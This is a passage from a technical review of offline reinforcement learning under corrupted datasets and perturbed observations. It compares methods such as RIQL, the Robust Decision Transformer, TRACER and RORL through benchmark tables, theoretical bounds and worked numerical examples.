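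Yang, Zhong and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the Huber loss recovers the right value even if the errors have very heavy tails. The proof assumes that the errors average to zero. An adversary who always picks a low-value next state violates that assumption, yet RIQL still averaged 54.0 under adversarial dynamics corruption, compared with 9.3 for IQL.

The quantile replaces the minimum of two Q-value estimates, which usually helps IQL but hurts it under dynamics corruption. IQL trains two Q-functions and uses the lower estimate. The estimates tend to differ more on corrupted records, so taking the minimum lowers the value of those records and gives them less weight in the imitation. When Yang, Zhong and colleagues trained IQL with a single Q-function instead, it did worse under most kinds of corruption but better under dynamics corruption.

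The reason is that the underestimates compound. Extreme targets push the two Q-functions apart, and V learns from the minimum of the two. The next round of targets includes V, so the error carries over. If taking the minimum subtracts 5 in each round and the discount factor is 0.99, the errors add up to 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500. A state with a true value of 300 is then estimated at −200. If the gap between the Q-functions widens as the values fall, the values can keep falling without limit. EDAC takes the minimum over a larger ensemble, so the same process may explain its collapse, but Yang, Zhong and colleagues demonstrate it only for IQL.

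RIQL trains three or five Q-functions and takes the α-quantile of their estimates instead of the minimum. For estimates of 285, 292, 296, 299 and 303, an α of 0 gives the minimum, 285. An α of 0.1 gives 287.8, 0.25 gives 292, and 0.5 gives the median, 296. Yang, Zhong and colleagues set α to 0.5 on Hopper with dynamics corruption, which removes the pessimism of using a low quantile.

RORL and RIQL both lower value estimates when the members of their ensembles disagree. RORL does this outside the dataset, while RIQL does it for recorded transitions because the records themselves may be corrupted.

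When states, actions, rewards and next states were all corrupted at once, each of RIQL's three additions improved its score, and the Huber loss helped most. The Huber loss helped more than the quantile estimator against corrupted rewards and next states, but less against corrupted states and actions.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues obtained these scores by choosing α, δ and the ensemble size separately for each task and each kind of corruption, but someone with a suspect dataset usually does not know which entries are false. The settings that worked best against mixed corruption included an α of 0.1, which is lower than they recommend for dynamics corruption alone. In their advice on δ, they also say that a smaller value brings the loss closer to the squared loss, but their formula implies the opposite.

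RIQL also has clear limits. At a corruption scale of 2, adversarial action corruption reduced its score to 7.9 on Walker2d and 23.8 on Hopper, close to the scores of much simpler methods. At a scale of 1, it performed worst when states were corrupted. Yang, Zhong and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since the policy learns from states unlike those it meets at deployment.

### The Robust Decision Transformer

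False states do less damage to a learner that bases each action on more than one state. The Decision Transformer (DT) is a sequence model with no Q-function. It predicts the next action from the most recent steps, 20 of them in the experiments below. Each step includes a state, an action and a "return-to-go", which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. At deployment, the user specifies a high return, and the model chooses actions like those that led to high returns in the data.

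DT does not train on its own value estimates, so errors cannot build up through Bellman targets as they do in IQL. A corrupted reward changes the return-to-go of every earlier step in the episode, but only as one term in a long sum. If the current state is corrupted, the model can still use the 19 steps before it. Xu and colleagues found that a longer history helped in some tasks, while the return-to-go mattered more in others.

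Their Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) predicts rewards as well as actions and adds three defences.

Embedding dropout makes the model less dependent on any one feature. The network first turns each state, action and return-to-go into a longer list of numbers, called an embedding. During training, RDT sets a random 10% or 20% of these numbers to zero, so the model has to predict the action from the rest. Deleting whole states, or individual dimensions of the raw state, worked less well. Xu and colleagues attribute this to corrupted trajectories having less redundant information.

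Gaussian weighting gives less weight to records that the model predicts badly, because a false action or reward usually produces a larger error. The weight is exp(−βe²), where e is the prediction error and β sets how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, errors of 0.2, 1 and 2 give weights of 0.96, 0.37 and 0.02. The model may also ignore true but unusual records. This technique helped most overall in the ablations.

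Halfway through training, RDT begins iterative data correction. It flags actions or rewards whose prediction errors are typically five or six standard deviations above the mean, replaces them in the dataset with the model's own predictions, and recalculates the returns-to-go. Correction starts this late because precision was low earlier in training. By the halfway point, 80% to 90% of the flagged actions were in fact corrupted.

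RDT does not correct states. Xu and colleagues tried correcting them, but performance dropped, probably because a state has many more dimensions than an action and predicting it means learning how the environment works. When they corrupted only one kind of entry, they enabled correction only for that kind. This again gave the learner information that a real user may not have.

### How much better is RDT?

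Xu and colleagues focused on small datasets. They used 10% of the trajectories for the three usual tasks, which are from the MuJoCo group (named after the physics simulator), and 1% for Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated hand. They also used the full datasets for Kitchen, in which a simulated robot arm operates appliances. The first column below averages 27 combinations of task and corrupted entry, and RDT scored highest in 24 of them. The other columns are for the full MuJoCo datasets. All the corruption was random.

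| Method | Small data, all tasks | Full MuJoCo: states | Full MuJoCo: actions | Full MuJoCo: rewards | Full MuJoCo: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT | 57.8 | 46.9 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 53.3 |
| DT | 45.1 | 42.1 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 48.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 31.1 | 26.2 | 25.0 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| RIQL | 29.3 | 22.7 | 57.8 | 60.4 | 47.0 |
| UWMSG | 3.5 | 8.2 | 47.4 | 51.3 | 35.6 |

RIQL did worse than behaviour cloning on the small datasets, but much of that may be due to the shortage of data rather than the corruption. A shortage alone can lower scores considerably. Behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so false rewards don't affect it, but its average score in the false-reward tests on the three MuJoCo tasks fell from 28.7 with the full datasets to 10.6 with a tenth of the trajectories.

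With the full datasets, RDT's lead over RIQL shrinks from 28.5 points to 6.3. The remaining lead comes entirely from false states, since RIQL is slightly ahead with false actions and rewards. Xu and colleagues store whole trajectories, so RIQL faces state corruption and dynamics corruption together. If 30% of states are false, about 51% of transitions (1 − 0.7²) contain at least one.

RIQL may not have finished learning, either. Xu and colleagues trained it for 1,000 epochs, a third as many as in the original paper, and say it may need more epochs with full datasets. In the original paper, RIQL averaged 72.7 with false actions and 70.5 with false rewards, well above the scores here.

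Part of DT's strength comes from its transformer network rather than its way of learning. When Xu and colleagues gave RIQL's policy the same network, its overall performance improved considerably, especially on Adroit, though RDT still performed better. The same change did not help UWMSG.

RDT's advantage was largest when actions were adversarially corrupted, which is where plain imitation is weakest. On the small datasets in that setting, RDT averaged 45.3, compared with 22.1 for DT and 6.3 for behaviour cloning. High rates of state corruption still hurt RDT, as expected, since it has no way to repair states.

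### Weighting records by uncertainty

UWMSG and TRACER use uncertainty about a record's value to decide how much the record should count. Chenlu Ye and colleagues designed UWMSG in 2023 to protect MSG from false rewards and next states by giving less weight to records whose value the Q-ensemble is unsure of. In Yang, Zhong and colleagues' tests, it raised MSG's average under random corruption from 17.0 to 34.0, still far below RIQL's 60.0. The average rose from 20.3 to 55.6 with false rewards, but only from 7.2 to 9.6 with false next states. Yang's team suspects that UWMSG's uncertainty estimates are unstable.

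*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRACER, which starts from RIQL and replaces each single Q-value with a distribution of possible returns. The broader the distribution, the higher its entropy, and TRACER divides part of each record's loss by the exponential of that entropy. That part therefore counts about 37% as much for a record with an entropy of 2 as for one with an entropy of 1. In the paper's experiments, batches of corrupted records usually had higher entropy than batches of clean ones, and did so more reliably as training went on.

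TRACER scored slightly higher than RIQL under random corruption (61.1 against 60.0) and adversarial corruption (58.1 against 56.2), but these differences are too small to settle which is better. UWMSG averaged 34.0 in the RIQL paper and 27.5 in the TRACER paper under nominally the same random corruption, so results can differ between research groups by several times TRACER's lead.

The gap was a little wider when all four entries were corrupted at once, with TRACER scoring 24.5 and RIQL 20.3. Both scores are low. When each entry is corrupted at a rate of 0.3, about 76% of transitions contain at least one corrupted entry. Behaviour cloning, which imitates all the data, averaged 16.0 in the same tests, only 8.5 points below TRACER, the best method.

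### Repairing the data first

In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested perfect filtering on the three MuJoCo tasks by deleting exactly the records whose states they had corrupted. Performance did not fully recover, particularly with small datasets. Deletion leaves gaps in the trajectories, and DT and RDT failed on the filtered data because they need unbroken sequences.

ADG repairs the false records instead, including the states that RDT leaves alone. It uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise that has been added to data. An ordinary diffusion model trained on a partly corrupted dataset would learn to reproduce the corruption, so ADG proceeds in stages:

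1. A first model trains only at high noise levels, where the added noise drowns out the corruption already in the data.
2. That model estimates how much noise each record contains, and ADG flags the records with high estimates.
3. A second model trains on the unflagged records, then cleans the flagged ones with the help of the steps before and after them.

Any offline method can then learn from the repaired dataset. Liu and colleagues report that ADG improved every method they combined it with and achieved state-of-the-art results. The repaired data were about as good as perfectly filtered data for methods that learn from separate transitions, and much better for sequence models.

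No single method is currently best. TRACER has the highest average on RIQL's benchmark, by a small margin, but RDT and ADG were tested on data stored in a different way, so their scores cannot be compared with TRACER's. ADG can also be combined with the other defences. Xu and Chen likewise report that changing the optimiser to sharpness-aware minimisation improves both IQL and RIQL.

Other recent work moves further from the original benchmark. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) applies the same kinds of corruption to agents that continue to learn online after offline training, and corrupts both the offline and online data. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) tests DriftQL on a robot-arm task and a maze task after replacing 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with random ones. DriftQL was the strongest method on the arm task at every level. On the maze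 task, ReBRAC did better at lower levels, but DriftQL led at 40%. The paper describes the replacement as a change to the rule for collecting the data. If the simulator carried out the random actions, the data accurately record clumsy behaviour, which is an easier problem than false records.

### Limiting the influence of a bad record

These defences all limit how much a bad record can change the learned function. With a squared loss, a record's influence on the function grows in proportion to its error. The Huber loss caps that influence, and Gaussian weighting reduces it again once the error is large. With Gaussian weighting at β = 1, the influence peaks at an error of about 0.7 and is almost zero by an error of 3. The weights in RIQL, UWMSG and TRACER depend on uncertainty instead, so they can reduce a record's influence even if its error is small. RDT and ADG replace the bad entry, and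 weighted imitation limits how much a false value can affect the policy.

In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle in a theoretical study of an adversary who can change a fraction of the trajectories in any way. They estimate values with regression that tolerates outliers, and prove that the shortfall from the best policy then grows with the square root of the corrupted fraction. Their setting has more features than trajectories, but only a few features matter. They show that in this setting, guarantees based on lowering the value of each uncertain state-action pair separately can fail, even with clean data.

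All of these methods depend on most of the relevant records being correct. If false records outnumber true ones in some part of the state space, the true ones look like outliers, and the learner may discount or overwrite them. This danger is greater with a deliberate attacker, who can concentrate false records in one region, than with random errors spread across the dataset.

None of this makes the policy smooth, so a learner can ignore every false record and still end up with a policy that reacts sharply to a small observation error.

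## Does either kind of robustness imply the other in theory?

Neither kind of robustness implies the other. A learner that ignores every false record may still react sharply to observation errors, and a perfectly smooth policy may be wrong because its training data were wrong.

Researchers have proved a bound on the return an agent can lose under each threat. Both proofs use the same inequality but apply it to different pairs of policies, so a small loss under one threat does not limit the loss under the other.

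### The bound for perturbed observations

The bound that Zhang and colleagues used to justify their smoothing penalty concerns a single policy π that has finished training. Let V(s) be the return it earns from state s with true observations, and Ṽ(s) the return it earns when the worst possible adversary chooses its observations. The adversary may replace s with any ŝ in the permitted set B(s). Its choice must follow a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. Then

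max [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

where the left-hand maximum is over all states, and the right-hand one is over all states s and all permitted ŝ. D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The constant is

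α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max

where γ is the discount factor and R_max is the largest absolute reward.

The proof treats the attacked policy as a second policy, which does in state s what π would do in ŝ. It then applies a result from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) that compares the returns of two policies in the same environment. Changing the policy can lower return both by making the agent take worse actions in the states it visits and by changing which states it visits. *Constrained Policy Optimization* bounds the shift in visited states by the average difference between the two policies' action distributions, so a single measure of difference accounts for both losses.

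The paper's constant α is slightly too small, as a two-state example shows. An agent earns 1 at each step it stays in a good state. If it leaves, it earns −1 on that step and every later one, because it can never return. The discount factor γ is 0.5. With true observations, the policy always stays, so its return is 2. The adversary can show it an observation that makes it leave with probability 0.01 at each step, which lowers the return to about 1.921. The loss is therefore about 0.079, but α is 2 × (1 + 0.5/0.25) = 6, so the paper's bound allows a loss of only 6 × 0.01 = 0.06.

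The proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the term for worse actions. Restoring it makes the constant 2R_max/(1 − γ)², which is 8 in this example and allows a loss of 0.08. At the usual γ of 0.99, the correction increases the constant by only about 1%, and it does not affect the case for smoothing.

A bigger limitation is that the bound is loose. At γ = 0.99, the corrected constant is 20,000 R_max, but the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200 R_max, so the bound is uninformative once D_TV reaches 0.01. In the earlier example of a hopper's torque with a standard deviation of 0.2, shifting the mean from 0.5 to 0.55 already gives a D_TV of 0.10. For a deterministic policy, any change in the action gives a D_TV of 1, so Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the actions before they apply the bound. The bound is a good reason to smooth a policy, but it is a poor estimate of how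 much an attack will reduce the return.

### The bound for corrupted data

Yang, Zhong and colleagues proved their bound for IQL, the weighted-imitation method on which they built RIQL. It compares two policies, π_IQL, which IQL learns from clean data, and π̃_IQL, which it learns from corrupted data. Both then act on true observations. The difference between their returns is at most

[√(2M) R_max/(1 − γ)²] (√ε₁ + √ε₂) + [2R_max/(1 − γ)²] √(Mζ/N)

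The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of records in the dataset.
- ε₁ and ε₂ are imitation errors, for clean and corrupted data respectively. Each measures how far the learned policy is from the weighted mixture of recorded actions that IQL trains it to copy. They usually shrink as the dataset grows.
- M measures coverage. Neither of those two mixtures, followed as a policy, would reach any state-action pair more than M times as often as the pair occurs in its own training data.
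- ζ is the total amount of corruption, the sum of 2ζᵢ + log ζᵢ′ over all records i.
- ζᵢ is the most by which a false reward or next state could change the one-step value target at record i.
- ζᵢ′ accounts for false states and actions. It is the largest ratio, in either direction, between an action's probability in the corrupted data and its probability in the clean data at state sᵢ.

Suppose the clean data contain the right action 90% of the time in some state, and an attacker flips 30% of the records there. The right action's share falls to 66% and the wrong action's rises from 10% to 34%. The largest ratio is 0.34/0.10 = 3.4, and its logarithm is about 1.2. Because of the logarithm, even a ratio of 100 would add only 4.6 to ζ.

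The theorem also assumes that the learner has already found the optimal value function. It therefore covers only the imitation step, not the runaway value estimates that harmed IQL most under dynamics corruption.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues conclude that IQL is robust as long as ζ grows more slowly than N, because the corruption term then goes to zero. But in their experiments they corrupt a fixed 30% of the records, so ζ grows in proportion to N. If each corrupted record adds at most 1 to ζ, the corruption term is proportional to the square root of the corrupted share (√0.3, or about 0.55), so it does not shrink as the dataset grows.

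Even the limit of 1 per record is generous, because the definition of ζᵢ takes the worst case over every value function between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), including functions that jump between two almost identical states. In an environment without randomness, moving a recorded next state by any distance therefore gives a ζᵢ of R_max/(1 − γ), or 100 R_max at the usual discount factor. A tiny sensor error in the log counts as much as a wildly false record, whereas in the bound for perturbed observations, distance usually decides which states belong to B(s).

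The ratio ζᵢ′ has a similar problem in tasks like Hopper, where the exact same state hardly ever occurs twice. The data usually contain only one action for each state and give every other action a probability of zero, which makes the ratio infinite. Taken literally, the theorem applies only to problems with few enough states and actions for the data to contain each combination many times.

### Where the two bounds meet

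Underneath both theorems is one inequality. For any policies π and π′ acting in the same environment,

return of π − return of π′ ≤ [2R_max/(1 − γ)²] · average D_TV(π(·|s), π′(·|s))

where the average is over the states that π′ visits. Yang, Zhong and colleagues derive it as a step in their proof, written with a distance twice as large as D_TV and a constant half the size. The corrected constant for perturbed observations is exactly the same.

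Perturbed observations change the policy's input, so π′(·|s) is π(·|ŝ), whereas corrupted data changes the policy function itself, so π′(·|s) is π̃(·|s). Smoothing reduces the effect of the changed input, while defences against corruption bring π and π̃ closer together.

The three-state example of Zhang and colleagues shows that a learner can be robust to either corrupted training data or perturbed observations without being robust to the other. With γ = 0.99, the example's best policy earns 100 with true observations and 0 under attack. A learner that recovers this policy exactly from corrupted data therefore loses no return to the corruption, but it loses its entire return when its observations are attacked.

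Robustness to perturbed observations does not imply robustness to corrupted training data either. Suppose a learner must choose one of the example's two actions and use it in every state. False observations cannot hurt it, because its policy ignores them. Based on the paper's values, the average return over the three starting states is 67 for action 1 and 33 for action 2. If false rewards in the training data make action 2 look better, the learner loses about half its return, even though its policy is perfectly smooth.

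However, bounds for the two kinds of robustness can be added. Suppose that perturbing an observation changes the clean-trained policy's action distribution by at most a in D_TV, and that corrupting the data changes the learned policy by at most b in any state. Switching from the clean-trained policy with a true observation to the corrupted-data policy with a perturbed one then changes the distribution by at most a + b. Applying the inequality to this sum bounds the joint loss.

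The theorem for IQL bounds only an average over the states a policy visits, so it does not supply such a b. The adversary chooses what the policy observes, and it may choose a state where the data are sparse and the two learned functions differ widely. A guarantee for the joint setting would also need to bound the effect of corruption at the perturbed states.

### A one-step example

An invented task illustrates the independence of the two defences. The state s is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The right action is 1 if s is positive and −1 if it is negative, and the loss is the squared difference between the policy's action and the right one. The dataset is unlimited, and an attacker flips 30% of the recorded actions before training. At deployment, an adversary shifts the observed state by 0.1 towards zero, and past zero if s is within 0.1 of it.

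**With neither defence**, the learner minimises squared error, so it fits the mean recorded action. This is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 for positive s and −0.4 for negative s. With true observations, the loss is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 for every s. The adversary can push the observation across zero in the 10% of cases where s is within 0.1 of zero. The policy's action then has the wrong sign, and the loss is (1 + 0.4)² = 1.96. The average loss under attack is 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 1.96 = 0.52.

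**With a median fit**, the learner minimises absolute error, so it recovers the majority action, which is correct. (RIQL's Huber loss falls between squared and absolute error.) The loss with true observations is 0. But when a perturbation pushes the observation across zero, the policy chooses −1 instead of 1, at a loss of 2² = 4, so the average loss is 0.1 × 4 = 0.40.

**With smoothing**, a straight ramp replaces the jump at zero. The action is c · s/0.3 when s is within 0.3 of zero, and c or −c beyond that, where c is 0.4 for the mean fit and 1 for the median fit. The task is symmetric, so positive states are enough. With true observations, the ramp contributes

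∫₀^0.3 (1 − c·s/0.3)² ds = 0.3 (1 − c + c²/3)

to the loss. For c = 0.4 this is 0.196, and the flat part adds 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.252, for a total of 0.45. For c = 1 the ramp contributes 0.10 and the flat part nothing.

Under attack, the policy observes s − 0.1, so the ramp affects true states from 0 to 0.4 and contributes

∫₀^0.4 (1 − c·(s − 0.1)/0.3)² ds

For c = 0.4 this is 0.310, and the flat part adds 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.216, for a total of 0.53. For c = 1 the total is 0.4³ / (3 × 0.3²) = 0.24, and the flat part again adds nothing.

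The table also shows how far each policy's action can move, first when the observation shifts by 0.1 and then when corrupted data replace clean data.

| Defence | Largest change from a shifted observation | Largest change from corrupted data | Loss, true observations | Loss, perturbed observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Median fit | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
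| Smoothing | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The median fit removes the whole effect of corruption, but it also makes the policy more sensitive to its observations, because the correct policy it recovers has a bigger jump at zero than the undefended policy. Perturbation adds 0.40 to its loss, compared with 0.16 for the undefended policy. Its loss under attack is still lower, because its loss without perturbation is 0. A defence against corruption can therefore seem to help or hurt with perturbed observations, depending on whether one compares scores under attack or each policy's drop from its score on unperturbed observations.

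Smoothing, by contrast, cuts the policy's sensitivity to a sixth but does not change the damage from false actions. With clean training data, the same ramp would lower the loss under attack from 0.40 to 0.24, but with corrupted data and a mean fit, it raises the loss slightly. That increase depends on the ramp's width. A ramp over states within 0.2 of zero gives a loss of 0.42 without an attack and 0.50 under attack. But no width brings the loss under attack much below 0.50, because smoothing cannot turn an action of 0.4 into 1.

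If the attacker flips 60% of the actions, the median fit picks the wrong action everywhere. Its loss is 4 even with true observations, compared with 1.44 for the mean fit.

This example leaves out Bellman targets, which spread errors between states, and later steps, in which mistakes add up. It also assumes unlimited data, so it misses one way smoothing might help. With few records, a flexible network could memorise individual flipped actions, and a smoothness penalty would push it to average over neighbouring records instead.

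### Is a corrupted state just a large perturbation?

RORL's smoothing is unlikely to protect against false states in the dataset. Each corrupted record pairs a false state with the action for the true one. A smooth policy treats neighbouring states alike, which should help when the two states are close, but they are almost never within the distance over which RORL smooths.

RORL's largest training radius was 0.07 standard deviations, whereas the usual random corruption adds an independent, uniform error of up to 1 standard deviation to each of Hopper's 11 state dimensions. Each error has a 0.07 chance of falling within RORL's radius, so the chance that all 11 do is 0.07¹¹, or about 1 in 5 trillion.

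The mismatch is worse with the settings that Yang, Bai and colleagues actually used. They used a radius of 0.07 only to smooth the policy on Walker2d, which has 17 state dimensions. On Hopper they smoothed within 0.01 and applied the out-of-distribution penalty within 0.03. Even a radius of 0.3, the largest perturbation in their tests, would include only about 2 corrupted Hopper states in a million.

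Smoothing could still have some effect over longer distances if recorded states between the true state and the false one form a chain of overlapping neighbourhoods, but the permitted changes add up along the chain. The largest of the 11 errors averages 0.92 standard deviations, about 13 times the radius of 0.07. If a torque may change by 0.05 within one radius, it may change by 0.65 over 13 of them, which is enough to make a hopper fall. Independent errors in every dimension may also produce combinations of posture and speed that no real hopper reaches, in which case few records would link them to the true state.

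A much larger radius would cover more of the corrupted states, but it would also force the policy to act similarly in states that need different actions. It wouldn't help with corrupted actions and rewards, because these don't change the recorded state.

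## What happened when policies were trained on corrupted data and then shown perturbed observations?

RORL, which uses smoothing to help protect against perturbed observations, failed after training on corrupted data. RIQL and the plain Decision Transformer (DT) tolerated some corruption but lost much of their performance as the perturbations grew. The Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) did best throughout and stayed fairly stable even under the largest perturbations.

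These results come from *Robust Decision Transformer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that introduced RDT. They agree with the theory, in which neither kind of robustness guarantees the other. But the experiment covers only two groups of tasks and lacks the comparisons that would show why RORL failed.

Other experiments come close to the joint setting but do not test it. In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, the agent learns from both the corrupted offline data and the corrupted online data, so both are training-data corruption. Ayabe and colleagues perturbed both the training data and the deployed robot, but they perturbed actions rather than observations.

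### What Xu and colleagues tested

The joint experiment uses three Kitchen datasets and three Adroit tasks, in which a simulated hand opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. The smallest Kitchen dataset has 19 trajectories and 3,680 transitions, and the other two each have 613 trajectories and 136,950 transitions. For each Adroit task, Xu and colleagues kept 1% of the expert trajectories, which left 50 trajectories and 10,000 transitions.

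In the main test, Xu and colleagues randomly corrupted states, actions and rewards, each at a rate of 0.3 and a scale of 1. If the three were sampled independently, about 66% of time steps contain at least one corrupted entry (1 − 0.7³). RORL and RIQL learn from transitions, which also include the next state, so about 76% of their records contain at least one corrupted entry. In further tests, the researchers corrupted only the states, only the actions or only the rewards.

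Xu and colleagues then ran the trained policies with perturbed observations, at scales of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. One attack perturbed the observations at random. Another, the action-difference attack, sampled 50 permitted observations and chose the one that most changed the action of a separate IQL policy, which they had trained on clean data. They repeated each experiment with four random seeds.

Xu and colleagues plot the joint results as curves and do not list the scores. The axis labels for the main test go up to 40 for Kitchen and 80 for Adroit, so the best scores were probably near those values. The further tests start at a perturbation scale of 0, where the observations are accurate, so the scores there should match those from the ordinary corruption benchmark. The table gives the benchmark scores by task group and by which entry was false. RORL was not part of that benchmark.

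| Method | Kitchen: states | Kitchen: actions | Kitchen: rewards | Adroit: states | Adroit: actions | Adroit: rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT | 43.8 | 43.1 | 54.9 | 93.9 | 96.5 | 104.1 |
| DT | 33.3 | 23.1 | 44.6 | 84.7 | 73.2 | 83.8 |
| RIQL | 28.3 | 31.5 | 46.3 | 38.1 | 39.6 | 39.1 |
| Behaviour cloning | 16.8 | 22.8 | 36.3 | 57.8 | 49.1 | 69.7 |
| CQL | 4.3 | 6.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
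| UWMSG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

### Did smoothing protect RORL from corrupted data?

RORL's smoothing did not protect it enough to learn these tasks. Xu and colleagues write that RORL "fails on these tasks due to data corruption". This is unsurprising, since the corruption moved states much further than the distances over which RORL smooths.

Xu and colleagues also say that corruption caused the failure, which is harder to establish. They give no score for RORL trained on clean Kitchen or Adroit data, so it might have failed on these tasks even without corruption.

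CQL is pessimistic about unseen actions, and UWMSG, like RORL, uses a Q-ensemble. Both scored about 0 on Adroit whether the states, actions or rewards were corrupted, while behaviour cloning scored between 49 and 70 on the same data. UWMSG also scored 0 on all three Kitchen datasets. When a method gets the same score under all three kinds of corruption, the cause may well be something the tests share, such as the task or the amount of data.

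A shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation. With false actions, UWMSG scored 33.0 on a Hopper dataset of 32,921 transitions, but 0 on a Kitchen dataset more than four times as large. Kitchen's sparse rewards probably matter too, because they provide little signal for training a Q-function. Its demonstrations may also contain too few mistakes for a learner to value actions correctly, whereas the Hopper data include many because they come from an agent that was still learning.

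There is also good evidence that corrupted training data alone can severely degrade a Q-ensemble, even on tasks it otherwise learns well. EDAC lost more than two thirds of its clean-data score on the full MuJoCo datasets in the RIQL benchmark. In the same paper, Yang, Zhong and colleagues varied the corruption rate on Walker2d and found that EDAC and MSG, another Q-ensemble method, were highly sensitive to corrupted states, rewards or next states even at a rate of 0.1.

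SAC-N, which uses N Q-functions, is even closer to RORL because it is the general form of the algorithm that RORL starts from. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023), which introduced UWMSG, reported that SAC-N performed poorly and unstably on adversarially corrupted data. In some cases SAC-N and EDAC improved at first and then got much worse. The paper suggests that the damage takes time to accumulate because each round of Bellman targets passes errors on to the next.

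This delayed collapse also makes it unclear whether RORL would have done better with more training. Xu and colleagues trained their baselines for 1 million steps by default, whereas Yang, Bai and colleagues had trained RORL for 3 million. The extra steps might have helped RORL learn the tasks, but they might equally have given the corruption more time to do damage.

RORL may have failed because it cannot learn Kitchen and Adroit from these datasets even without corruption, or because the corruption prevented it from learning a policy it otherwise could have learned.

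### What would a fair test of RORL look like?

Even if corruption caused the failure, we would not know whether smoothing had reduced the damage. For example, a score of 5 for RORL would still count as a failure, even if the same ensemble without smoothing would have scored 0.

To test whether RORL's defences against perturbed observations also help with corrupted training data, someone could train SAC-10 and RORL separately on clean and corrupted data, then test all four agents with accurate observations. SAC-10 is RORL without the smoothing losses and the out-of-distribution penalty. If corruption lowered RORL's score less than SAC-10's, the defences would have carried over in part. A fifth agent, with the penalty but no smoothing, would show which of the two had helped. Of these results, Xu and colleagues report only those for RORL trained on corrupted data.

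The choice of task also matters. If corruption reduces both methods' scores to 0, a small benefit from smoothing won't show up, and if corruption barely affects either method, smoothing has little damage to prevent. Walker2d with adversarially corrupted actions might be suitable. In the RIQL benchmark, EDAC averaged 41.9 on that task, compared with 83.2 with random action corruption, so a similar method would have room to do better or worse. But the standard deviation was 24.0 across four seeds, so the test would need many more runs.

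Xu and colleagues left the MuJoCo tasks, including Walker2d, out of the joint experiment. They defer "robustness improvements over MuJoCo tasks" to future work, which could mean that they did not run the tests or that RDT did not do well in them. MuJoCo results would have been the easiest to interpret, because RORL's clean-data scores and its robustness to perturbed observations are best known on those tasks.

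### Did tolerance of corrupted data help with perturbed observations?

RIQL and DT both learned something useful from corrupted data, but Xu and colleagues report that their performance dropped significantly as the observation perturbations grew larger. RDT remained stable up to a perturbation scale of 0.5 under both attacks. It also outperformed them on Kitchen and Adroit when only one kind of entry in the training data was corrupted.

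RIQL's additions to IQL might still have given some protection against perturbations, making its decline smaller than IQL's would have been. Xu and colleagues used an IQL policy to compute the attack but did not test IQL under it, so their results do not show whether this happened.

DT and RDT make a better comparison, because RDT is DT with reward prediction and three defences added. RDT was much steadier than DT, so these additions seem to have helped with perturbed observations as well. This is the most direct evidence that a defence against one threat can carry over to the other.

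The additions may have helped only indirectly, though. Both models trained on corrupted data, and DT learned the tasks less well. If DT's hand barely grips the ball while RDT's grips it firmly, the same small error in the observations could make only DT's hand drop it. RDT's advantage would then come from repairing more of the damage from training, and might disappear if both models had trained on clean data. Testing both after clean training would settle this, but Xu and colleagues do not report such a test.

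The experiments also do not show which of RDT's parts made it steadier under perturbed observations. The tests that removed and added parts one at a time used corrupted training data but accurate observations at deployment.

The curves are harder to compare because the methods start at different scores. With false states, DT starts at 84.7 on Adroit and RIQL at 38.1, so RIQL could lose its entire score and still show a smaller drop than DT. Dividing each method's scores by its score at a scale of 0 would correct for this, but the result would be unreliable for any method that starts near 0.

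RIQL's starting scores are also uncertain. With false actions, it averaged 29.6 on the door task with a standard deviation of 29.1, which suggests that some runs learned to open the door and others hardly did. It is hard to tell from an average curve for such runs how a competent RIQL policy responds to perturbations. The decline in score may be less uncertain, because the same trained policies can be tested at every perturbation scale.

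### Did false states in the training data help at deployment?

Training on corrupted states might prepare a policy for perturbed observations, much like training a network on inputs with deliberately added noise. A record with a false state pairs a wrong observation with the action that suited the true state. Under perturbed observations, a policy likewise receives a wrong observation and has to output the action for the true state. DT and RDT would train on many false states, since at a corruption rate of 0.3, a 20-step training sequence contains six on average.

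A simple case shows how large the benefit might be. The state s is a single number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the right action is ks, where k is a constant. A learner fits a straight line to the recorded states and actions by least squares.

With clean data, the fitted slope is k. Corruption at a rate of 0.3 and a scale of 1 adds noise with an average variance of 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, which lowers the slope to k/1.1, or 0.91k. The policy becomes slightly less sensitive to its observations.

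At deployment, random perturbation at a scale of 0.5, the largest in the joint experiment, adds noise with a variance of 0.5²/3 = 0.083. The best slope under those conditions is k/1.083, or 0.92k. Training on data corrupted by the usual protocol happens to produce almost exactly this slope. Compared with the clean-data slope, it lowers the mean squared error in the action by only about 7%, from 0.083k² to 0.077k². When observations are accurate, the slope learned from corrupted data adds an error of 0.008k², whereas the clean-data slope adds none.

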